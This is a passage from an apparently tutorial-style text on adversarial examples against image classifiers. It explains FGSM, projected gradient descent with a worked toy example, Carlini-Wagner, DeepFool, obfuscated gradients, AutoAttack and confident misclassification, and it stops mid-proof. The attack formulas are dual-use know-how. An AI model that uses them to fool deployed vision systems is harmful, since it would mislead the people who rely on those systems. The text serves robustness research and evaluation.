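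A small bound, by contrast, can rule out adversarial examples. If the whole network had a bound of 1, the gap between two logits could change by at most √2 times the L2 norm of the perturbation, so no perturbation with a norm below 1.41 could overturn a lead of 2. With a bound of 793,000, the same calculation rules out only perturbations with a norm below 0.0000018, which is too small to be useful. The lead matters as much as the bound, since doubling every logit doubles both.

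### Images and their perturbed versions in different linear regions

A ReLU network is linear only until a unit switches on or off, so the linear explanation depends on whether units switch between the image and its perturbed version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every switch along a straight line between two images. Within one linear region, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the method can solve for the point where that input crosses zero. It does this layer by layer, dividing the line into segments on which the network is exactly linear.

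Sotoudeh and Thakur examined lines from images to versions altered by the fast gradient sign method, all of which the network classified differently from the originals. The lines crossed many linear regions. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of regions per unit of distance along these lines to that along random perturbations of the same size was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The networks were therefore usually less linear in the attack direction than in a random one, though about a quarter of the attack lines crossed no more regions per unit of distance than the random ones.

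These counts refute the strict claim that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear explanation could still hold if the gradient stayed roughly constant from region to region. But when they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, the average error exceeded 250%, so they conclude that the linear approximation is poor even in this weaker sense.

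The second measurement is less decisive than it looks, because the attack depends only on how fast the loss rises along one line. Suppose the gradient in a later region is the original gradient plus an unrelated vector 2.5 times as long. The error is then 250%, but along the attack direction the original entries still add up while the unrelated ones mostly cancel, as random signs do. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values and gradient entries of similar size, the unrelated part would typically change the slope by only about 5%. If the new gradient instead pointed systematically against the old one, the slope would collapse, even though the overall error could be the same.

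*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different defences and attacked them with perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than one 8-bit step. Across these networks, the average size of the input gradient almost determined how often an attack succeeded. Networks trained with a penalty on large gradients also resisted attacks that recompute the gradient at every step, about as well as networks trained on perturbed images. If curvature caused most of the damage, penalising the gradient at the original image should have helped much less. The finding holds for very small perturbations, and the linear approximation may be worse for large ones.

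The idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear has less support. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance than ordinary networks, so they were more linear. A perfectly linear function can resist perturbations if its slope is shallow. The linear explanation is still right that many small aligned effects add up, but the damage they do depends on how steep the loss is.

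### Gradient size and image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues express the steepness in a form that covers both kinds of budget. For a small budget, the largest possible increase in the loss is approximately

- ε × (sum of the absolute entries of ∇ₓL) under an L∞ budget;
- ε × (Euclidean length of ∇ₓL) under an L2 budget.

Images of different sizes can be compared fairly if the L2 budget grows with √n, which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. The increase in the loss is then proportional to n times the typical size of a gradient entry, as it is with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. For vulnerability to stay the same as images get larger, the entries would have to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

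In a newly initialised network, the gradient entries shrink more slowly. Programs usually set the initial weights at random, with a typical size proportional to one over the square root of the number of inputs to each unit. This scaling keeps the total of the random contributions to a unit about the same size however many there are, so signals neither shrink nor grow too much as they pass through the layers. For a single unit connected to all n pixel values, the gradient entries are the weights, and the sum of their sizes grows like n/√n, or √n. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to n because they held the average weight size constant.

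With this scaling, the average weight in the pelican example would be about 1/388, or 0.0026, instead of 0.01. An aligned change of one 8-bit step would then move the gap by 1.5, not quite enough to overturn a lead of 2. Doubling the height and width of the photograph would quadruple n and double the movement to 3.0. The lead would stay about the same, because the scaling is designed to keep ordinary scores steady. The same one-step change would therefore overturn it in the larger photograph.

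Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √n growth also holds for a broad class of deep ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Each gradient entry is a sum over all paths from one pixel value to the output, and the weight scaling exactly compensates for the number of paths. The proof assumes random weights, which training changes, and does not formally cover networks with connections that skip layers.

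They therefore also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. As the images got larger, the sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew in proportion to √n and the networks became more vulnerable, but their clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Training on perturbed images weakened this growth with image size and eventually removed it, but by about that point clean accuracy had started to fall.

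During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap between the two increased with √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, a network may return to the gradient size it had before training. This may explain why a result about random weights describes trained networks so well.

### Whether dimension itself is to blame

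Tanay and Griffin dispute that more pixels make a classifier more vulnerable. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, they argue, then w·x grows in proportion to n just as w·δ does, and the ratio between them stays constant. They trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added. Both misclassified 2.7% of unaltered digits. Raising the error rate to 99% took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The perturbations were therefore just as visible in the larger images, which have 51 times as many pixels.

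Tanay and Griffin reached a different conclusion from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues because the two groups studied weights that relate differently to the images. Tanay and Griffin's weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, so each additional pixel of a digit increased both the lead and the effect of the attack. The weights of a newly initialised network have no such relation to the images. Their contributions to the ordinary score largely cancel, so their total grows only with √n times the average weight, while an attacker can make all n contributions add up. The attack's effect relative to the lead therefore grows with √n. Training could in principle remove this disadvantage, but ordinary training did not do so in the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment.

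Enlarging images by copying pixels cannot make the task itself harder. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels to separate the limits of a task from the failings of a classifier. A robust classifier for the small digits can also classify the large ones if each block is first averaged into a single pixel. If no pixel value in a block changes by more than ε, the average doesn't either, so the robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of ε is at least as high as before. Ordinarily trained classifiers nevertheless became more vulnerable on the larger digits. Using a theory about the space that whole classes occupy, Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, not dimension, is the primary cause of vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that higher resolution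 should make real photographs easier to classify, and they blame the classifiers.

Copied pixels add no detail, so experiments that use them provide little evidence about photographs with higher resolution. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and synthetic pictures that the classifier had to attribute to one of ten image generators. For each dataset and size, they combined four network designs with four kinds of training or defence, producing 192 trained networks in total. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded.

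This threshold generally fell as resolution rose, including for networks trained on perturbed images. For a classifier built on CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, the threshold on the seed photographs fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 pixels per side to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400. The root-mean-square change needed fell from about a third of an 8-bit step to about a tenth. That classifier first resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which may account for part of the drop, but the other designs showed the same general trend without resizing.

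*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* found that robustness tended to fall as images grew, in 2019 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of photographed house numbers. But robustness was also worse for very small images under every attack except Carlini and Wagner's, perhaps because these images held too little information to separate the classes well.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. Resizing simultaneously changes the number of pixel values, the detail in the images and how a given architecture processes them, so either the data or the architecture could explain their results. The enlarged digits and CIFAR-10 images are more informative because enlarging them does not change the information they contain. They show that ordinary training can make a network more vulnerable at a larger image size even when a classifier that is no more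 vulnerable exists.

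## Algorithms that climb the loss, and where they fail

The linear approximation that explains how small changes add up also gives the quickest way to compute a perturbation. Close to an image x,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL·δ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ. An attacker who accepts the approximation therefore only has to make ∇ₓL·δ as large as the budget allows. This is a weighted sum of the pixel changes, with the gradient's entries as weights, so under an L∞ budget the best choice is the same as for a linear score:

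δ = ε sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method. An L2 budget limits the length of δ instead, and the sum is then largest when δ points the same way as the gradient:

δ = ε ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

Here ‖∇ₓL‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length. If the gradient is (3, −4, 0) and ε is 0.05, the L∞ formula gives (0.05, −0.05, 0), which raises the approximate loss by 0.35, and the L2 formula gives (0.03, −0.04, 0), which raises it by 0.25. Both formulas solve the linearised problem exactly as long as no pixel value leaves the range from 0 to 1. Each needs only one forward and one backward pass. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

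### The panda and the gibbon

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, using a photograph that it classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They added ε sign(∇ₓL) to the photograph, with ε = 0.007, and the network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. That left at most 0.7% for panda, so the loss for that label rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96. They had not chosen gibbon as a target. The network classified the sign pattern alone as a nematode with 8.2% confidence.

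KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the change to the panda image applies to the 32-bit numbers the network receives and is too small to alter the 8-bit version. If so, saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would restore the original. This is hard to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' description of ε as the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit encoding, since a change of one full step would survive saving. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by rounding every altered pixel value to one of the 256 levels before counting an attack as successful. When rounding spoiled an attack, they could always repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

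A single step works well when any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network Inception v3 classified correctly, looking for the smallest ε that worked on each. The single step produced a wrong label for every picture, at an average ε of 0.004. When they chose a target label at random, it succeeded on only 2% of the pictures, whatever the ε. The success rate for random targets rose to 99% when they divided the move into many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one.

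The gradient at the original image describes the loss only very close to that image, so some of its signs may be wrong by the end of a full step of ε. In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues therefore strongly discourage the one-step method for both attack and defence.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual remedy is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, promoted as the standard attack. The name comes from minimisation. Here the method ascends the loss, or equivalently descends its negative. Under an L∞ budget it works as follows:

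1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its entry's sign.
3. Project the result onto the budget by cutting any change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Clip any pixel value below 0 or above 1 to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically between ten and a few hundred times, and keep the altered image with the highest loss.

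Under an L2 budget, the program moves along the gradient rather than its signs, and it projects by shrinking the whole perturbation. If δ is (0.03, −0.04, 0) and the budget is 0.04, δ has length 0.05, which exceeds the budget, so the program multiplies every entry by 0.8.

An invented model with two classes, pelican and speedboat, is small enough to attack by hand. Its input is an image with three pixel values, (0.50, 0.98, 0.20), and pelican is correct. Near this image, the speedboat logit minus the pelican logit is

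g = −0.9 + 20δ₁ + 10δ₂ + 1000δ₃(δ₁ − 0.02)

The loss is log(1 + exp(g)), which rises whenever g does, so its input gradient has the same signs as the gradient of g. The gradient of g is 20 + 1000δ₃ for the first pixel value, 10 for the second and 1000(δ₁ − 0.02) for the third. The best direction for the third value depends on the current first value, which cannot happen in a linear model. Let ε be 0.03 and α be 0.02.

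Suppose the random start is δ = (0.01, −0.01, 0.02). The rates there are 40, 10 and −10, so the first step adds 0.02 to the first two changes and subtracts 0.02 from the third. The result, (0.03, 0.01, 0), is within every limit. The rates are now 20, 10 and 10. The third rate has switched sign, so the second step adds 0.02 to all three changes and gives (0.05, 0.03, 0.02). Projection cuts the 0.05 back to 0.03. The second change is within the budget, but it would take a pixel value from 0.98 to 1.01, so clipping reduces the change to 0.02.

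| | Perturbation δ | Pixel values | g | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0, 0, 0) | (0.50, 0.98, 0.20) | −0.9 | 0.34 |
| Random start | (0.01, −0.01, 0.02) | (0.51, 0.97, 0.22) | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| After one step | (0.03, 0.01, 0) | (0.53, 0.99, 0.20) | −0.2 | 0.60 |
| After two steps | (0.03, 0.02, 0.02) | (0.53, 1.00, 0.22) | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Fast gradient sign method | (0.03, 0.02, −0.03) | (0.53, 1.00, 0.17) | −0.4 | 0.51 |

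After two steps, g is positive and the model predicts speedboat. The fast gradient sign method fails on the same image. The third rate is −20 at the original image, so the method's single step lowers the third pixel value, although raising it is better once the first value has gone up.

### Many peaks of similar height

The loss in this example reaches its maximum of 0.80 at two separate points, δ = (0.03, 0.02, 0.03) and δ = (−0.03, 0.02, −0.03). The loss is lower between them, so a search that climbs towards one will not normally reach the other. A network's loss can have a vast number of such local maxima within the budget. Some may be higher than others, and a gradient search does not reveal whether the one it reached is the highest.

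Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by running projected gradient descent on five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started from 100,000 random points for each image and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist perturbations. The end points were about as far apart as two random points within the budget, and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. The runs had therefore reached many different maxima of almost the same height. Based on this, they conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would find much higher losses than projected gradient descent does.

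The experiment is good evidence that a bad starting point will rarely ruin a search. It does not establish that the highest loss is near the cluster, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. If only one starting point in a million led to such a maximum, 100,000 random starts would miss it about 90% of the time. All the runs also used cross-entropy, so any weakness caused by that loss would affect them all.

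Later attacks found somewhat more errors in the same researchers' networks. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. On the MNIST network, one of Croce and Hein's stronger gradient searches lowered accuracy to 89.75%, while a random search that used no gradients lowered it to 88.56%. The conjecture concerns only attacks that use gradients, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show that a search without gradients can find errors that a good gradient search misses.

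Croce and Hein also criticise the fixed step size α, because the search jumps over maxima if α is too large and covers little ground if it is too small. Their variant, Auto-PGD, begins with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. On their 43 L∞ models, average robust accuracy under cross-entropy was only 0.84 percentage points lower with Auto-PGD than with the best fixed-step version. Switching to a margin loss lowered it far more.

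### A loss too flat to climb

Cross-entropy is hard to climb when the model is very sure of the correct label, because the weights in its input gradient add up to 1 − p_y, which is then close to zero. A defence called defensive distillation caused this by accident. It trains a first network with the logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. It then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again at temperature T, and runs it without the division.

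When trained at T = 100, the second network compensates for the division by producing far larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. If the pelican logit's lead over its nearest rival grows from 2 to 200, the rival's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The input gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it never leaves its starting point. Existing attacks succeeded about 95% of the time on ordinary networks but 0.5% of the time on distilled ones.

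Defensive distillation did not remove adversarial examples. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the same scaling, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

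Their own attack avoids the softmax altogether. To find the smallest L2 change that yields a target label t, it solves

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖₂² + c × max(highest other logit − z_t, 0)

The second term, a margin loss, is positive while another class scores higher than the target and zero once the target scores highest. After that, the search only has to shrink the perturbation. As in Szegedy and colleagues' method, the program searches for a suitable c separately for each image. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, Carlini and Wagner write each one as (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the search vary wᵢ freely.

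Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST, with random target labels. Cross-entropy and the margin both succeeded on every image, but the average L2 norm of the perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin. On defensively distilled networks, the margin-based attack succeeded on every image and needed only slightly larger perturbations than on ordinary ones.

The gradient of a margin loss does not vanish when the model is confident, but the loss still scales with the logits. Croce and Hein remove this dependence by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and they call the resulting loss the difference of logits ratio. In their tests, one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 93.52% had an apparent robust accuracy of 89.48% when the search used cross-entropy, and zero when it used a targeted version of the ratio.

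### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

DeepFool does without a loss and estimates where the closest decision boundary lies. For a linear model the distance is a matter of geometry. If the correct class leads class k by zᵧ − zₖ, the L2 distance to the boundary between them is

(zᵧ − zₖ) / ‖∇zₖ − ∇zᵧ‖₂

and the shortest route runs along ∇zₖ − ∇zᵧ. Suppose pelican leads speedboat by 2 and heron by 3, and the corresponding gradient differences have lengths of 4 and 10. The boundary with speedboat is 0.5 away and the boundary with heron only 0.3, so heron is the closer wrong answer even though its logit is lower.

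A network is not linear, so the program moves to the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients there and repeats until the label changes. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced the method, likens this to Newton's method for solving equations. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the program then lengthens the perturbation slightly, for example by 2%, so that the image is clearly across the boundary.

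DeepFool is fast and needs no value of c, but it does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. On the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner tested, its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.85. Their attack reached 0.17 by trying every wrong class and keeping the one that was easiest to reach, but it needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as earlier L2 attacks.

### Gradients that mislead the search

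Defensive distillation was an early example of a defence that makes the input gradient useless without making the network any more robust. Attacks that rely on the gradient then fail, but their failure is not evidence of robustness.

A simple example is a system that rounds every pixel value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels before passing the image to an ordinary network. A very small change to a pixel value almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The levels are 1/15 apart, so a value is never more than 1/30, or about 0.033, from the point where it would round differently. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can push about 94% of evenly spread pixel values across such a point. A standard gradient attack would make the system look almost perfectly robust, even though an attacker can change most of the values the network receives.

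Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which defences spoil gradients, and a countermeasure for each:

- **Missing or incorrect gradients**, as with rounding. The attacker runs the defence as usual on the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For rounding, the approximation can simply be a step that leaves the image unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.
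- **Random gradients**, from defences that alter the image or the network by chance each time. A single gradient reflects one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients**, from defences that process the image through a long loop before classifying it. The attacker describes the image by other variables, chosen so that the loop leaves it unchanged, and searches over those variables without differentiating through the loop.

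Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018. All nine were claimed, without a proof, to be robust against attackers who know the parameters. Seven depended on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of them and to 55% for the other. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that spoiled gradients explained their robustness.

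They also list five symptoms that should make a researcher suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than a repeated one;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none;
- a larger budget does not lead to more errors.

Each of these should be impossible if the gradient search works properly. For instance, an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the image completely. But a defence with none of the symptoms may still have spoiled gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had nevertheless come to treat the list as a sufficient test. Its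 criticism concerns defences that inject random noise into the network.

### AutoAttack and current practice

The failures of 2018 did not end the problem. By 2020, researchers had guidelines for testing defences, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the need to tune each attack by hand for each new defence, and designed AutoAttack to run with the same settings on every model. It combines four searches:

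| Component | What it searches for | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label within the budget | Input gradient, 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio | Each of nine likely wrong labels within the budget | Input gradient, 100 steps per label |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary attack | The smallest perturbation that gives each of nine likely wrong labels | Repeated steps to an estimated boundary, much like DeepFool |
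| Square Attack | Any wrong label within the budget | Random changes, up to 5,000 queries, no gradients |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Combining them helps because they have different weaknesses. On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, the boundary attack found no new errors. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 39.99%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is among the symptoms Athalye and colleagues list. Together the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% reported by the defence's designers.

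Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recently published defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one, where the difference was only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of these. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. They also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step for three of them, and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all nine.

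These results support Croce and Hein's view that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defence. Croce and Hein do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Because its settings are fixed, a designer can create a defence that happens to defeat all four components. Only an adaptive attack, which is built for a particular defence, would then expose the weakness.

AutoAttack is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of what makes networks leak their training data, ran it on 1,024 validation images at several L∞ budgets. The paper describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark and cites a 2019 checklist that calls for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks and a check that each search has converged. AutoAttack provides the variety and automates the convergence checks, but researchers still have to design the adaptive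 attacks. Using 1,024 images also limits precision, since at a robust accuracy near 50% the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

### Upper bounds from attacks and lower bounds from proofs

Attacks can only put an upper bound on robust accuracy, because when one attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed.

Formal verification instead tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. The share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One method replaces each pixel value with the range the budget allows, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on each unit's output. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, no attack within the budget can succeed. The proof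 doesn't depend on gradients, so a defence cannot pass by hiding them.

The ranges are usually too wide. Suppose a pixel value v can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit outputs v, and another outputs 1 − v. Their sum is always 1, but the method uses only each unit's range, 0.4 to 0.6, so it computes a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the sum. This extra width builds up over many layers, and the method may then fail to prove that an image is robust even when it is. More exact methods track how the units depend on one another, but they need far more computation.

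When designers train a network to make its robustness easy to prove, its proven robust accuracy can be close to its accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model of this kind at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Its verified robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,332 therefore have a proof of robustness, 604 have a known error, and 64 remain undecided. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that defences with proofs could not yet compete with adversarial training when the perturbations were large.

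## Why the wrong answer comes with high confidence

An attack succeeds as soon as a wrong class has the highest logit, however narrow the lead. Yet the altered pig and panda both received their wrong labels with about 99% confidence, more than the original pictures had received for the correct ones. Much of the explanation lies in the softmax function, which turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities. For any two classes j and k,

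pⱼ / pₖ = exp(zⱼ − zₖ)

The softmax exponentiates the difference between two classes' logits to give the ratio of their probabilities. Adding 1 to the difference multiplies the ratio by e, or about 2.7, and adding 5 multiplies it by about 148. The many tiny pixel changes in a perturbation add up to a single shift in this difference, which can make the classifier highly confident in the wrong class.

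The pelican photograph has logits of 4 for pelican, 2 for speedboat and 1 for heron. Changing every pixel value by one 8-bit step raises the speedboat logit by 5.9 relative to the pelican logit. If the two classes share this shift evenly and heron stays at 1, the pelican logit falls to about 1.05 and the speedboat logit rises to about 4.95. The probability of speedboat then rises from 11% to 96%, and the loss rises from 0.17 to 3.9. The odds change from about 7 to 1 in favour of pelican to about 49 to 1 in favour of speedboat.

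When there are more classes, the top class needs a larger logit lead to reach high confidence, because the small probabilities of the other classes add up. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a lead of 5 over every other class gives a confidence of 13%, while a lead of 10 gives 96%.

### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

In the pelican example, speedboat draws level once the shift reaches 2, which takes about a third of an 8-bit step. The rest of the step only makes the wrong answer more confident:

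| Change to each pixel value | Shift | Pelican | Speedboat | Heron | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.17 |
| 0.34 of a step | 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.76 |
| 0.68 of a step | 4 | 11% | 84% | 4% | 2.17 |
| One step | 5.9 | 2% | 96% | 2% | 3.94 |

A search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the second row, while a search for the highest loss continues to the last row. An adversarial example may therefore have low confidence because the search stopped early, even if the network is just as easy to attack as any other.

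*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Minimal perturbations are useful for studying how sensitive a network is. The survey argues that for a security test, it is more reasonable to assume that an attacker will use the whole perturbation budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible.

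A perturbation of the same size can also lower a network's confidence in a correct answer. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) starts with a photograph of a Samoyed that a network labels correctly with 40.1% confidence. One perturbation with ε = 0.03 makes the network give a wrong label with 76% confidence. Another with the same ε leaves the label correct but lowers the confidence to 2.3%.

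The pelican table assumes that the logits keep changing at a constant rate. Goodfellow and colleagues found straight segments in the logits of a handwritten 4, which suggests that this assumption can hold roughly over long distances. The network classified the digit correctly only in a narrow range around the original, and its predictions became extreme as ε grew, even after the image had stopped looking like a digit. If one class's logit lead grows steadily with ε, the odds in favour of that class grow exponentially. In the pelican example, a second 8-bit step would raise the confidence in speedboat from 96% to 99.9%.

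Once the confidence is close to 1, it can hardly rise further, but the logits can. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox so that ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, labelled it a radio. Their three altered versions had radio logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, but the confidence rounded to 1 in all of them. The highest logit for any unaltered image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52. The researchers did not limit the size of the perturbations, so these figures are weak evidence of what small perturbations can do.

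Ozbulak and colleagues also raised the logits of two wrong classes together. Raising each logit lowered the other class's probability, so the confidence could stay just above 50% however high both logits went. A classifier can therefore respond very strongly to a perturbation even when its softmax confidence is low.

### Three classifiers on the same digits

The type of classifier also affects how confident its mistakes are. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. They compared a linear softmax classifier, a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) and a radial basis function (RBF) network.

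| Classifier | Error rate | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The maxout network made fewer mistakes than the softmax classifier but was more confident in them. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed images at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (That budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't comparable with 8/255.)

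In a linear classifier, a class's score keeps rising as the image moves in the direction of that class's weights, however far it goes. In the RBF network, each class has a centre μ where its probability is highest, and the probability falls with distance from that centre in every direction. In the simplest case, the probability is exp(−β‖x − μ‖₂²), where β is a positive constant, so tripling the distance from the centre reduces a probability of 60% to about 1%. A perturbation that moves an image away from the correct centre usually leaves it far from the other centres too, so no class gets a high probability.

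The 1.2% is not quite comparable with the other two figures. Ten softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is always at least 10%. The RBF formula gives each class a separate probability, and all ten can be close to zero. But the RBF network's confidence averaged 60.6% on unaltered digits, so the drop to 1.2% on its mistakes is still very large.

RBF networks generalise poorly, so they have not replaced other networks. Moving a pelican slightly to the left in a photograph can put the pixel values far from an RBF unit's centre, even though the image still shows a pelican. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of network by building deeper ones with RBF or similar units. Every version that resisted the perturbations had a high error even on its training images.

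### Confident labels for noise

Networks can also be confident about inputs that are pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 noise images, drawing each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever an MNIST classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made an error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The linear softmax classifier made an error on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. The maxout network's errors were spread unevenly across the digits, with 45.3% classified as a 5 and none as an 8.

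About two-thirds of the values in this noise lie below 0 or above 1, so the samples are not valid images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used slightly blurred noise within the valid range. Their ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of only 46% on this noise, but their CIFAR-10 network averaged 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on real test images. When they searched within an L∞ distance of 0.3 of each noise image for the highest confidence, the average rose to almost 100% for both networks.

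Newer networks have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) start from a black image, repeatedly set a randomly chosen pixel value to a random number, and keep each change only if it raises the network's confidence in a chosen class. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. The search had changed only 1.25% of the pixels for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16, and the resulting images looked like scattered specks. Retraining the networks with such images as an extra class did not stop the method, although it then needed more attempts.

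These images show that it is easy to find meaningless images that a classifier labels with high confidence. They came from a search, so a typical speckled image may not get a confident label.

### What the proof about ReLU networks covers

Hein and colleagues prove that almost any ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident far from its training data. The argument follows a single image x as all its pixel values are multiplied by a growing number α:

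1. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions.
2. The point αx moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the point can't leave one and return to it later. It must eventually stay in one region for good.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ holds the region's weights for that class and aₖ is a constant.
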